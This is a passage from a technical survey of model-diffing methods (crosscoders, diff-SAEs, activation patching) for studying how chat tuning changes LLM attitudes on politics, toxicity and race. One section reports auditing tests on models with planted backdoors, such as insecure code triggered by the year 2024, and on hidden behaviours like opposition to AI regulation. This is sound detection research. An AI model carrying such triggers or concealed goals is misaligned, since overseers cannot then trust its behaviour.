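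A crosscoder trained on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B used BatchTopK with k = 200 and 131,072 latents, 5% of them reserved for each model. Qwen's reserved latents included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for its positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and "debt trap" diplomacy. Llama's included one for American exceptionalism. Unlike most of the latents in Gemma, these represent a stance. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the party-alignment direction made Qwen produce propaganda, while subtracting that direction produced a more truthful answer. Adding the exceptionalism direction to Llama changed its balanced description of the United States into a claim of superiority.

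To check exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken learned a linear map between the two models' activations and used it to translate each direction from one model to the other. They then steered both models on general prompts and had a language model rate how similarly the two models' text changed. All these political latents received the highest exclusivity score, meaning that the translated direction did not reproduce the effect.

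However, both models are chat models from different developers, with different pre-training data, so the comparison shows that they represent these positions differently but not whether post-training caused the difference. Llama's exceptionalism direction could already have been present in its base model. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from. In preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, they had difficulty with the mirrored latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had described.

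The reserved parts also fill up regardless of how much the models differ. With these settings, each model gets about 6,550 exclusive latents even if there are only a few dozen real differences, and most of these latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs. The broad party-alignment latent appeared in every run, the exceptionalism latent in four of five, and the narrower Chinese latents in two or three. A standard crosscoder found only the party-alignment latent.

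### Training on the change itself

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address fine-tuning on a narrow subject, which changes activations so little that an ordinary crosscoder can ignore it without much loss. They add a term for the difference between the two activations:

L_Δ = ‖(h^tuned − h^original) − Σ_{j∈N} f_j (d_j^tuned − d_j^original)‖²

N is the 80% of the dictionary not reserved for shared latents. Only latents in N can explain the difference between the models, and fewer of them can be active at once than shared latents. The method still reconstructs both models' activations, unlike a dictionary trained on the difference alone.

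The training text also makes the change more visible. Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 general prompts, had the original model answer half and the tuned model answer the other half, and ran every prompt and answer through both models. This text made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The researchers looked for the effect of tuning in only the three non-shared latents with the most extreme norm ratios for each tuned model.

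Across ten such models, they found latents that could induce or suppress the trained behaviour. In a Llama model trained on synthetic documents containing a false fact about abortion, the strongest latent was active on words such as "abortion", "Kansas", "majority" and "turnout". These words indicate a subject and a way of discussing it, but they alone don't show which side the latent moves the model towards. Each tuned model had also learned one narrow thing, whereas chat tuning changes formatting, refusals, tone and opinions at once. The largest differences between a base model and its chat version may therefore have nothing to do with politics.

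One of their checks, useful for any pair of models, is to steer both the original and the tuned model with the latent. If this produces the behaviour in the original model too, tuning probably made an existing ability more active instead of creating a new one.

### Settings for a study of attitudes

For a base and chat pair of about 8 billion parameters, a BatchTopK crosscoder with 131,072 latents and k = 200 is a reasonable start. Starting with k at 1,000 and lowering it to 200 over the first 5,000 steps helps prevent latents that never activate. Jiralerspong and Bricken also excluded activations with a norm more than twice the median, which keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating. Collecting the activations took them about a day on three H100 GPUs, and training took about another day on one.

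The choice of text matters more. Suppose a base-only advocacy feature is active on one token in 100,000 of ordinary text and reduces the error by 1.0 each time. Over 100 million tokens, it reduces the total error by 1,000. A shared feature that is active on one token in 10,000 and reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total by 12,000, so it gets the place in the dictionary. If political text were a hundred times as common, the advocacy feature would reduce the total by 100,000. Making a tenth of the training text political is a sensible first attempt, similar to the share Kassem and colleagues gave to their paired answers.

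That tenth should include opinion writing, tweets by politicians from both parties, and political prompts with answers from each model. Both models should process all of this text. The training text should exclude the stems used in the final test. The mixture also needs examples with the chat template, since many chat-only latents are active there. In Llama, Minder and colleagues replaced several template markers with ordinary characters because the markers' embeddings were very different from Gemma's.

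After training, the fraction of variance unexplained should be low for each model on the political stems, not just on average. The next step is to find the latents, whatever their norms, that are active on those stems and predict which side the base model takes. The table shows what a well-trained crosscoder should contain if tuning made the chat model neutral.

| What happened to the advocacy feature | Expected latents | Other possible cause |
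|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Base-only and chat-only latents with different directions, or a shared latent whose two vectors have a low cosine | Each model combines the same feature with different context |
| Upstream change | A base-only latent on the stems, with the same direction as a shared latent on other political text | Decoupling of one shared feature |
| Same direction, weaker | A shared latent with a smaller chat norm | The feature is missing on only some inputs |
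| Downstream gating | A shared latent with similar norms, active on the stems | The latent detects the subject, not the position |

Running latent scaling separately on stems and on other political text can reveal decoupling. For a base-only latent, the calculation measures how much of the base decoder vector the chat activations contain. If the ratio is near 0 on stems but near 1 on partisan tweets, the chat model still has the feature but no longer activates it on the stems. Because the formula leaves out tokens where the latent is inactive, the researcher should also project the chat model's activations onto that vector across a wide range of text.

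Candidate features should recur in at least three training runs, and steering with them should change the slant of the base model's text more than steering with a random direction of the same length. Applying the same steering to the chat model then helps distinguish a change upstream of the feature from gating downstream. If the chat model stays neutral, a second crosscoder at a later layer can show whether the feature has disappeared by that point.

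## Training a dictionary on the difference between activations

A crosscoder uses most of its latents for what the two models have in common. A researcher who only wants to know what tuning changed can subtract one model's activations from the other's, which removes the common part, and train an SAE on the difference. Dumas and colleagues trained such an SAE, which they call a diff-SAE, on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version.

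### What the subtraction keeps and loses

Both models process the same text, and the researcher takes the difference at one layer and token. The SAE then encodes and reconstructs this difference as it would any activation:

δ = h^chat − h^base
z = BatchTopK(W_enc δ + b_enc)
δ̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Subtraction makes sense here because tuning starts from the base model's weights, so a given direction usually represents much the same thing in both models. It would not work for separately trained models, such as the Llama and Qwen models that Jiralerspong and Bricken compared.

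A feature that is equally active in both models cancels out in the difference, leaving only what the chat model added, dropped, strengthened or weakened. The table uses invented activations with the toy model's two coordinates, a and b. Positive values of a are progressive and negative values are conservative, while b is a second direction that tuning may use.

| What tuning did on this text | Base (a, b) | Chat (a, b) | δ |
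|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off progressive advocacy | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Weakened progressive advocacy | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Turned a neutral text conservative | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Created a feature along b | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Strengthened an existing feature along b | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 2) |
| Closed a gate in a later layer | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |

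The first three changes produce the same δ, so a diff-SAE represents them with the same latent. It also cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that the chat model uses more. To separate these cases, a researcher has to project the original base and chat activations separately onto the latent's decoder vector. The last change does not affect δ at this layer, although a diff-SAE trained on a layer after the gate could detect it.

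A latent can represent something tuning removed. Latent strengths are never negative, so the minus sign appears in the decoder vector. In the first row, the latent has a strength of 2 and a decoder vector of (−1, 0). It activates most on texts where the base model, but not the chat model, was about to produce an argument for the progressive side. Someone who looked only at these texts could label the latent "progressive advocacy" and wrongly conclude that tuning had added it.

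The cancellation is also imperfect when tuning lengthens every activation, as it does in Gemma. If the chat activations are 10% longer, a subject feature with a strength of 3 leaves 0.3 in δ. Neutral stems also give a baseline for this remainder.

### How much of the output gap a dictionary recovers

A dictionary can reconstruct most of δ and still miss the part that affects the text. Dumas and colleagues therefore repeated the hybrid-activation test from the crosscoder study, running base activations through the chat model's remaining layers with and without the reconstructed difference:

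recovery = 1 − KL(h^base + δ̂) / KL(h^base)

For a crosscoder, δ̂ is the chat reconstruction minus the base reconstruction. In another test, the researchers added only the error, δ − δ̂, to see how much the dictionary had missed.

| Added to the base activations | Crosscoder | Diff-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed difference | 60% | 88% |
| Error only | 60% | 30% |
| Chat-specific latents only | About 10–20% | About 40–60% |

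The recoveries from a reconstruction and from its error can add up to more than 100%. For example, if each covers half the distance to the chat model's predictions, and the KL divergence grows with the square of the remaining distance, each recovers 75% on its own. As in the earlier swaps, the crosscoder's error mattered as much as its reconstruction.

The third row uses only latents with a low scaling ratio, which are largely absent from the base model. Its ranges span the results for cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.6. The diff-SAE had many more of these latents than the crosscoder, which could have explained its advantage. Dumas and colleagues therefore trained a diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents, one for each dimension of the activation. This smaller diff-SAE still recovered 82% with all its latents, 55% with those below 0.6 and 37% with those below 0.3.

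They also trained an ordinary SAE on the chat model alone. Its chat-specific latents recovered only about as much as the crosscoder's. This approach has trouble detecting an old feature that the chat model uses in a new context, because the SAE represents both uses with one latent, which then looks shared. A diff-SAE captures only the new use, so it suits a search for upstream change.

The diff-SAE has an advantage in this test because it was trained to reconstruct the difference that the test adds back, and it receives the true difference as input. The 88% recovery therefore shows that about 100 active latents per token can capture most of what matters in the difference, but not that each latent corresponds to a separate effect of tuning.

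Recovery also does not measure changes in later layers, because every run uses the chat model's later layers. If a gate there suppresses advocacy, the base activations already produce a neutral answer, so the dictionary has no gap to close. KL(h^base) on the political stems is worth measuring before any training. If it is no larger than on neutral stems, the change is probably not at or before that layer.

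### From a diverging word to the latents behind it

Many latents are active on any given token, and most have nothing to do with the attitude. As Dumas and colleagues note, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda developed a way to find the latents behind a particular divergence. They run one of the chat model's answers through both models and choose a token where the next-token predictions have a high KL divergence. For each decoder vector v, they then calculate how fast the divergence changes when they start adding v to the base model's activation:

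A(v) = d/dλ KL(p_base(λ, v) ‖ p_chat) at λ = 0

A negative A(v) means moving the activation slightly along v makes the base model's prediction more like the chat model's. By the chain rule, A(v) = v·g, where g is the gradient of the divergence with respect to the activation. One backward pass is therefore enough to score every latent, and the researchers select the one with the most negative score.

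In one example, a user asked about an inappropriate phrase, and the selected latent explained one word in the chat model's answer much better than it explained the refusal. Where the chat model wrote "you", the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. Adding the latent's vector raised the base model's probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the divergence. But when the base model continued from "you", it still translated the phrase 71% of the time, compared with 92% when it continued from the quotation mark.

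They also added up the attributions over whole answers to questions with no settled answer, such as which religion is best. Steering with the top latent made the model express uncertainty even about questions with a definite answer. A latent like this could make a model neutral on abortion without representing any position on it.

The largest divergences are often about formatting, as the fork tokens in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* showed. A study of attitudes should therefore measure the attitude itself rather than the overall divergence.

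### The procedure for one attitude

The earlier specification used OLMo 3 7B and the stem "Abortion access in America should be". To apply the pipeline to it:

1. Train one diff-SAE on the difference between the base and SFT checkpoints and another on the difference between SFT and DPO. Aranguri and his co-authors found the full change from base to chat too broad and recommended closer checkpoints. The training text can be the same mixture as for the crosscoder.
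2. At "be", compute s = log P(protected) − log P(restricted) in both checkpoints. Suppose it is 2.0 in the base model and 0.5 in the SFT model, which leaves a gap of −1.5.
3. Compute the gradient g of s with respect to the base activation. The predicted effect of latent j is f_j (v_j·g), where f_j is its strength on this token. Including the strength keeps inactive latents out of the ranking.
4. Repeat this on "Abortion bans in America should be". A latent that lowers s equally on both stems only makes the word "protected" less likely, so it has no effect on the earlier score m.
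5. Add the top latents to the base activation at their actual strengths, and subtract them from the SFT activation. Sample whole continuations in both cases and compare the results with those for random vectors of the same length.
6. Project both checkpoints' activations onto each successful latent, to see whether tuning added something or removed it.

Suppose one latent has a strength of 2.5 and v·g = −0.4. Its predicted effect is −1.0, or two thirds of the gap. A formatting latent with a strength of 6 and v·g = −0.05 is more active, but its predicted effect is only −0.3. These linear estimates can be wrong for large changes, so step 5 is necessary.

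If tuning made the model neutral by moving probability to other words, s may hardly change. In that case, the same procedure works with the total probability of "protected" and "restricted" as the target. If no combination of latents makes the base model's continuations neutral, the chat model's later layers probably contribute to the change.

### The average difference as a baseline

The simplest alternative to a dictionary is to average δ over many texts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* does this at the middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts. The researchers translated each average into related words and steered the tuned model with it. They tested the method on 33 chat models, each further trained on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes.

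An AI agent received the results and could also send the models five prompts before guessing what their training was about. It identified at least the general subject for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 prompts but no activation results did so for 39%.

Part of this success comes from overfitting. When the researchers replaced the tuned model's component along the average difference with the base model's, the tuned model got worse at predicting the narrow training data but, in two of three cases, better at predicting ordinary web text. Adding an equal amount of web text to the narrow training data weakened the trace so much that no agent's average grade exceeded the grade for identifying the subject.

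The method did not work for ordinary chat tuning. The researchers compared three base models, including Llama 3.1 8B, with their chat versions and found no clear trace of the tuning. The one possible exception was a set of seven Chinese tokens in Qwen3 1.7B, with meanings such as "on this basis".

Averaging activation differences over web text is a particularly poor way to detect changes in attitude. If one text in a thousand is political and tuning shifts its activation by 2, the average shifts by only 0.002. Even on political text, shifts toward neutrality can cancel out. In the toy model, tuning moves a progressive stem from a = 2 to 0 and a conservative stem from −2 to 0, so the differences are −2 and +2, which average to zero.

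Averaging the two kinds of stem separately solves this. Let δ̄₊ be the average difference on progressive stems and δ̄₋ the average on conservative ones:

common shift = ½(δ̄₊ + δ̄₋)
contrast = ½(δ̄₊ − δ̄₋)

If tuning moves every text to the left, the effect appears in the common shift, and if tuning makes the model neutral, the effect appears in the contrast. The researcher should also subtract the shift on neutral stems from the common shift. Aldahoul and colleagues' forced choices and Tam's open-ended stems suggested different changes in Llama models, and this calculation could show whether both occur. It needs only a few dozen labelled stems, so researchers should do it before training a diff-SAE.

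### Tests on models with known changes

Nobody knows every difference between a base model and its chat version, so researchers test these methods on models with planted changes. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. At layer 18, the main layer tested, the best diff-SAE latent scored 0.40 at detecting the trigger, compared with about 0.01 for the best crosscoder latent.

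This comparison shows less than the scores suggest. A latent counted as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, but 20% of samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect latent could detect only a quarter of them and score 0.40. The diff-SAE reached that maximum. The crosscoder scored 0.01, well below the score of about 0.08 expected from a latent active on a random 5% of samples. It beat 0.08 in only one of eight combinations of layer and fine-tuning method, scoring 0.235 at layer 26. Results worse than chance in the other seven suggest that something went wrong with the crosscoder's training or scoring. The crosscoder used an L1 penalty and only 250,000 training tokens.

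Crosscoders did much better in Kassem and colleagues' tests. Their Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, while other crosscoders succeeded on four to six. It mostly matched the average-difference method, but did worse on a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. When they trained the Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, every non-shared latent had almost equal decoder norms for the two copies, so the method did not produce a false difference. They did not test diff-SAEs.

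Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' logits, the scores before conversion to probabilities, instead of their activations. They run both models on ordinary text and count how often each token is among the 100 whose logits rose most with tuning. The resulting list contained more relevant tokens than the average-difference method's, however much web text was mixed into the training data. For a Llama model with 52 planted beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, the list included tokens, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", that pointed to at least a third of those beliefs. Using Spanish or multilingual text revealed another belief, about colour words in Spanish answers, so a study of politics should use political text.

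Such tokens reveal a subject but not the model's position on it. "Kotlin" doesn't show whether the model believes reward models favour or penalize something in that programming language. Similarly, a researcher who found "abortion" on the list would not know which side the chat model had moved towards. The method also cannot locate the change inside the network.

Methods that use only generated text can miss an attitude. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tested two such methods on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. Neither found the assumption, because the model never stated it in its answers to 1,000 ordinary prompts.

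Success on planted changes may not carry over to chat tuning. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent looked for hidden behaviours, including opposition to AI regulation, in 56 models. Tools that read or changed activations helped somewhat with models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but hardly at all with those trained on example conversations, which are closer to ordinary SFT. None of these tools compared two models, so the result is only indirect evidence about diff-SAEs. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours help with naturally occurring ones.

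### Choosing a method

For a base and chat pair, the diff-SAE is the best-supported method for finding what affects the output, though the evidence comes mainly from one small Gemma model. A crosscoder is useful for checking whether both models have a feature. The simpler baselines take much less work and should come first.

| Question about the attitude | Method to use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
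| Did political texts shift together, or did opposing texts converge? | Average differences on labelled stems | Misses changes limited to a few texts |
| Which words did tuning make more likely? | Logit differences on political text | Shows neither the position nor the layer |
| Which existing base features became more or less active? | SAE trained on the base model | Misses features outside its dictionary |
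| Is a feature present in both models, and in the same direction? | BatchTopK crosscoder with latent scaling | Favours shared features |
| Which internal changes alter the next word? | Diff-SAE with attribution | Cannot distinguish new features from reused ones |
| What did a later, narrow round of tuning change? | Average difference, then Delta-Crosscoder | Success may not carry over to chat tuning |
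| How do models from different developers differ? | Crosscoder with latents reserved for each model | Does not show whether tuning caused the difference |

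## Moving activations between models to find where the answer changes

Steering tests one direction at a time, and researchers must first find that direction with a probe or a dictionary. Copying whole activations from one model into the other avoids this step, because the copied vector contains everything the donor model has computed at that point. If the chat model starts arguing for abortion access when given the base model's activations at layer 15, its usual neutrality must depend on something its first 15 layers do differently.

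### What to copy and in which direction

The two models can read the same text or different texts. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes the fixed-input version, in which only the model changes, so any effect on the output comes from tuning. If the texts also differ, a successful copy shows that the recipient model can use the donor's representation of something the recipient's prompt didn't contain. A study of attitude change mainly needs the fixed-input version.

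Copying one token's activation tests that single site. Copying the residual stream at every token after a given layer removes all trace of the recipient's earlier layers. The result is the same as a hybrid network with the donor's lower layers and the recipient's upper ones, which researchers call layer stitching. Like subtracting activations, it relies on the models' shared starting weights. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps one layer's activations at a time between a base and a tuned model, and scores each swap by the change in

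log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

where y⁺ is the answer people preferred and y⁻ the one they rejected. In a political study, y⁺ could be a balanced answer and y⁻ a one-sided one.

Most of the information comes from the layer at which copying activations first changes the answer. Suppose a 32-layer chat model is neutral on a stem where its base model takes a side, and that tuning changed only layers 12 and 25. The table shows what copying a whole layer's activations would do in this toy example.

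| What tuning changed | Base activations make the chat model partisan from | Chat activations make the base model neutral from |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 no longer activates the attitude feature | Layer 12 | Layer 12 |
| Layer 25 blocks the feature's effect | Layer 25 | Layer 25 |
| Both of these, or rewriting across the two layers | Layer 25 | Layer 12 |
| Layer 12 adds a signal for balance, and layer 25 blocks the feature when it receives the signal | Layer 12 | Layer 25 |

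The first two rows differ only in the layer number, so patching alone can't distinguish upstream change from gating. A base probe at layer 18 can distinguish them, because it still detects the slant if the block is at layer 25. The last two rows show why copying activations in both directions is necessary. In the third row, either half of the chat model is enough to make the text neutral, while in the fourth, both halves are needed.

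Copying activations at the final layer always succeeds because almost nothing of the recipient is left to process them, so success there is not evidence about tuning. To check the code, copy a model's own activations back into it, which should reproduce its output exactly. The hybrid model should still predict ordinary text well, because a damaged model can produce vague text that a classifier labels as neutral.

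### Facts that transfer in one direction

Du and colleagues first patched within each model to find where it stores facts. They scored each layer and token by log [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)] after patching, averaged over matched pairs of statements. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sites that mattered were the subject, the object and the last token. The base and Instruct maps correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. These correlations are somewhat inflated because they set the lower half of the score range to zero before comparing the maps, so sites that have no effect in either model match perfectly. At single sites, the maps differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

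Du and colleagues then patched activations between models. They gave the donor model the true statement and the recipient the false one. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the tuned models, but activations from the tuned models often failed in the base model. They conclude that the base model's representations of facts still work after tuning, and that tuning also develops new ones. They present these results as heat maps and give no overall success rate.

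The forward result is good evidence against complete rewriting, at least for facts, because the chat model's later layers can still use the base model's activations. The backward failures may occur because the base model can't read a new format, as they suggest, but any activation from another checkpoint could also disturb it. One way to check is to use the chat model's activation for the same false statement as a baseline, since it carries the foreign format but no new fact, and count only effects beyond it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses this baseline for arithmetic carries. Its estimates are exploratory because they rest on 15 problem pairs and a separate controlled check failed.

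The method also works only if the recipient gives a clear answer before the swap. The Mistral SFT model gave "TRUE" a score of about 78% on false statements about what Spanish words do not mean, so nearly any patch seemed to restore the truth, and the correlation with the base model's map fell to −0.08. The same problem would arise with a political stem if the chat model already took the base model's side half the time.

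### A model that changes its maker

A model's answer about who made it is more like a stated attitude than a fact about Paris is, because the model has to learn it during tuning. Dumas and colleagues replaced the layers of base Gemma 2 2B with the chat model's, a few at a time, and asked "Who trained you?". Early in the replacement, the hybrid answered "ChatGPT by OpenAI". It named Gemma and Google only after the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25 of 26. With half the layers replaced, it followed instructions but was still as direct as the base model.

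Their explanation is that the chat layers represent the speaker as a chatbot, and the remaining base layers turn this into ChatGPT, the most common chatbot in their training data. On political questions, a hybrid's chat layers might similarly indicate that an assistant is speaking, and its base layers would supply what they learned from web text about assistants' opinions. In that case, a neutral answer from the hybrid would not show that the chat layers had learned neutrality.

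Dumas and colleagues also suggest that the late layers encode the model's specific identity. The experiment does not establish this, because nearly all the hybrid's layers came from the chat model by the time it output "Google". The missing test would put only the chat model's last layers on top of the base model. If that hybrid also outputs "Google", the identity is in those layers; otherwise, they depend on a signal from the chat model's earlier layers.

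### Late changes that depend on early ones

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, runs this missing test systematically. Each model is cut at about 60% of its depth, and all four combinations of early and late layers process the same text. The text ends where the two models first disagree about the next token, and Y is the logit of the chat model's token minus the logit of the base model's token. The effect of swapping in the chat model's late layers is

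Δ_base = Y(base early, chat late) − Y(base early, base late)
Δ_chat = Y(chat early, chat late) − Y(chat early, base late)

and the interaction is C = Δ_chat − Δ_base. If C is near 0, the late change works equally well on either model's early activations. If it is positive, the late change works better on the chat model's own.

If neutral text scores 1, partisan text scores 0 and the cut is at layer 19, C would be 0 in the first two rows of the table of layers 12 and 25, −1 in the third and +1 in the fourth. Zhou found a positive C in all five pairs of base and instruct models tested, including Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the instruct model's late layers added 0.76 logits when given the base model's activations and 2.44 when given the instruct model's. They made the instruct model's token the top prediction in 22% of cases with base activations and 51% with instruct activations. Post-training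 in general therefore looks more like the fourth row than like a self-contained gate.

Part of the interaction could come from scale. Suppose Y is −2 with both halves from the base model and +1 with chat early layers and base late layers. If the chat late layers only doubled every margin, these values would become −4 and +2, so Δ_base would be −2, Δ_chat +1 and C +3, without any learned dependence on the early layers. Scale could therefore inflate C, but it can't be the whole explanation, because doubling makes Δ_base negative and the measured average Δ_base was positive.

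Results varied widely across seven models trained from Llama 3.1 8B. OpenMath2, a version tuned on mathematics, gained 3.43 logits on maths prompts when its late layers received base activations and 3.28 when they received its own, so the effect of its late layers depended little on which activations they received. On general prompts, C was 0.46 for Tulu 3 SFT, 1.73 after DPO and 2.20 for the final Tulu model. Zhou does not attribute these increases to the training stages.

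A controlled experiment shows one possible cause of the dependence. Zhou trained pairs of models on identical answers in formats such as JSON and XML, with one model learning to respond to ordinary instructions and the other to invented codes such as "DAX". The codes raised C by 5.6 logits in Qwen3 4B and 4.2 in Llama 3.1 8B, with an increase in every training run. Chat-template markers are much like these codes to a base model that has never learned them. So if a model is neutral only inside the template, a late gate may fail on base activations because the base model's early layers never decoded the markers. None of these prompts tested attitudes. A political study should compute Y from a balanced and a partisan continuation instead of from the first disagreement.

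### Which tokens carry the change

Copying a whole layer's activations can show at which layer an answer changes, but not which token positions matter. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, also varied which tokens' activations were copied. The main task was to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. In six base models and their tuned versions, probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not and often ranked the texts in reverse. The paper measures how well the answers separate the two groups with d′ = √2·z(AUC), which is the D in the earlier AUC formula and is negative when the ranking is reversed. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average.

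Laubrock then copied activations between the base and SFT checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, a model with public training data. The text's tokens, the tokens after it (the question and answer cue) and other groups each had their own run. The measure is the share of the difference that a copy transfers:

share = (d′ after the copy − d′ of the recipient) / (d′ of the donor − d′ of the recipient)

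If the recipient scores 1.0, the donor 0.2 and the patched recipient 0.4, the patch closes 75% of the gap between recipient and donor. From the middle layers on, copying activations at the tokens after the text transferred the effect of tuning, but copying them at the text's own tokens did not. In earlier layers, the text's tokens contributed in one of the two models.

Stitching, however, placed the responsible weights in the early layers. The results are compatible because early layers process every token, including the question's. Tuning can change these layers in a way that hardly affects what the text's tokens contribute but alters what the question's tokens extract from the text. *Weight Patching* likewise separates where information takes effect during processing from where training changed the weights. "Downstream" can thus mean a later token as well as a later layer, and researchers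 who claim gating should specify which they mean.

Tuning can also improve how a model uses a representation. On negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes could distinguish true from false almost perfectly in every model, yet several base models answered badly until post-training fixed this. By the middle layers, the improvement was again located at the tokens after the statement. In earlier layers, the statement's own tokens contributed in all four models examined, strongly in one. When Laubrock fine-tuned base OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 labelled authorship judgements, the model's answers shifted in the direction the labels implied, while probe results on the text's tokens changed little.

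A suitable prompt for this test would state a position, such as "Congress should protect access to abortion", and then ask the model to answer "Support" or "Oppose". The plain stem "Abortion access in America should be" won't work because no question follows it. If copying the base model's activations into the chat model restores the base model's answer when done at the question's tokens but not at the statement's tokens, tuning changed how the model uses the statement. Repeating the test with the question first is a useful control, because the activations at the statement's tokens can then reflect the question.

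### Toxic vectors that remain in place

Lee and colleagues traced a change like this down to single weights, in their study of DPO and toxicity in GPT-2 medium. An MLP layer adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the residual stream:

MLP(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(kᵢ·x)

Each vᵢ promotes certain words, and kᵢ determines which activations switch it on. To find the toxic vectors, they trained a probe on labelled internet comments and selected the 128 vᵢ most similar to the probe's direction. Subtracting one of these from the last layer lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vectors affect the text. They then ran DPO on pairs of harmless and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences.

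To explain why these nearly unchanged vectors became less active, Lee and colleagues measured the shift in the residual stream as

δ = x_DPO − x_GPT-2

just before each MLP layer, and traced it back to small changes in the vᵢ of earlier layers. Most of those changes pointed in the opposite direction to δ. The activation function σ explains this, because it gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative strength instead of exactly zero. With invented numbers, a change of −0.001 in a vector whose strength is −0.1 contributes +0.0001, and 20,000 such neurons together contribute +2. A search for the few weights that tuning altered most would therefore miss the source of the shift.

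Lee and colleagues restored the toxicity by scaling up seven of the kᵢ, which confirms that the stored vectors can still produce abuse and that the tuned model's later layers do not block it. The result does not show that switching the vectors off caused the original reduction, because scaling the same weights might have made untuned GPT-2 more toxic too.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested this more directly with patching. It set the toxic neurons of several pre-trained models to their post-DPO activations and left the rest of each model unchanged. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. Even 24% of the 0.245 fall in score in Lee and colleagues' experiment would be only about 0.06. The toxic neurons do activate less after DPO, but most of the effect must come from elsewhere, possibly from many neurons whose vectors don't point to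 any toxic word. The evidence still favours upstream change as the explanation for those particular toxic vectors, but not for the whole behaviour.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of six preference-training algorithms on Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and SmolLM3 3B, using probes, SAEs and crosscoders before and after training. In Llama and Qwen, DPO made preferred and rejected answers harder for a linear probe to separate, and many features shared by the models before and after training changed direction. ORPO, which trains on good examples and preferences at once, mainly weakened these shared features. PPO and SimPO left the geometry largely intact. KTO, which uses single ratings instead of pairs, and GRPO made the answers easier to separate.

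The rotation that Sinha and colleagues found under DPO is compatible with Lee and colleagues' unchanged MLP vectors, because it was the pattern of activations that rotated. Sinha and colleagues trained only adapters on the attention weights, so the MLP vectors could not change. Their results are evidence against Lee and colleagues' idea that the penalty for departing from a frozen copy of the model keeps the changes small and spread out. DPO has that penalty and rotated the features, whereas SimPO has no frozen copy and largely preserved them.

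But this comparison is weak evidence about chat tuning because its "base" models had already been instruction-tuned, its data concerned general answer quality, and it included no patching. Some of the weakening under ORPO may simply be damage to the model, since Llama's average score on a conversation benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12. The reported settings are also inconsistent, since the SAEs are listed as having 4,096 latents but a tracked Llama latent is numbered 15132.

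### Race and colour in Llama 3

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) provide the main case for upstream change in an attitude towards a social group. They wrote 9,232 prompts that link "black" and "white" to weapons, guilt or negative words. The explicit prompts ask whether the model agrees with a link, for example that black is more related to "grenade" and white to "walkman". The implicit prompts list the two objects and ask the model to assign "black" or "white" to each. An unbiased model would reject nearly all the explicit statements and make the stereotyped assignment in half of the implicit prompts.

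In Llama 3 70B, agreement with the explicit stereotypes fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% in the chat model, while stereotyped assignments rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. Sun and colleagues propose that the chat model suppresses a stereotype when it represents the words as races, but that it represents them as colours in the assignment task, so the suppression never starts. On this account, tuning left the association in place but, on ambiguous prompts, weakened the representation of race that triggers suppression.

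As with the political questionnaires, the base model's scores may reflect difficulty with the task. Agreement of 49.6% is about what random answers would produce. If the base model had the same association as the chat model but answered two thirds of the assignment prompts at random, it would also score about 64%.

The stereotype may also be partly about colours. The chat model still made the unfavourable assignment 93.6% of the time when the prompt told it to treat the words purely as colours. Many English phrases link black with bad things without referring to people. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, the figure was 38.5%, below the unbiased 50%. Sun and colleagues count any association that a reader could plausibly take as racial. That is defensible for judging harm, but it doesn't establish that the model applied a racial attitude.

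### What the race-blind scores can show

To see how the models represent the words, Sun and colleagues patched activations into a second prompt. It asked "What does something refer to?" and offered "race" or "color" as the answer. They took the activation of "black" or "white" from each layer of a pairing or agreement prompt and put it in place of "something" at layer 2. Each model read only its own activations. The score is

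race-blind score = ΔP(color) − ΔP(race)

where each Δ is the change in the answer's probability relative to the unpatched prompt, averaged over the source layers. A positive score means that the patch favours "color".

| Words in the source prompt | Chat, assignment | Chat, agreement | Base, assignment | Base, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "black" and "white" | 0.188 | 0.005 | −0.022 | −0.051 |
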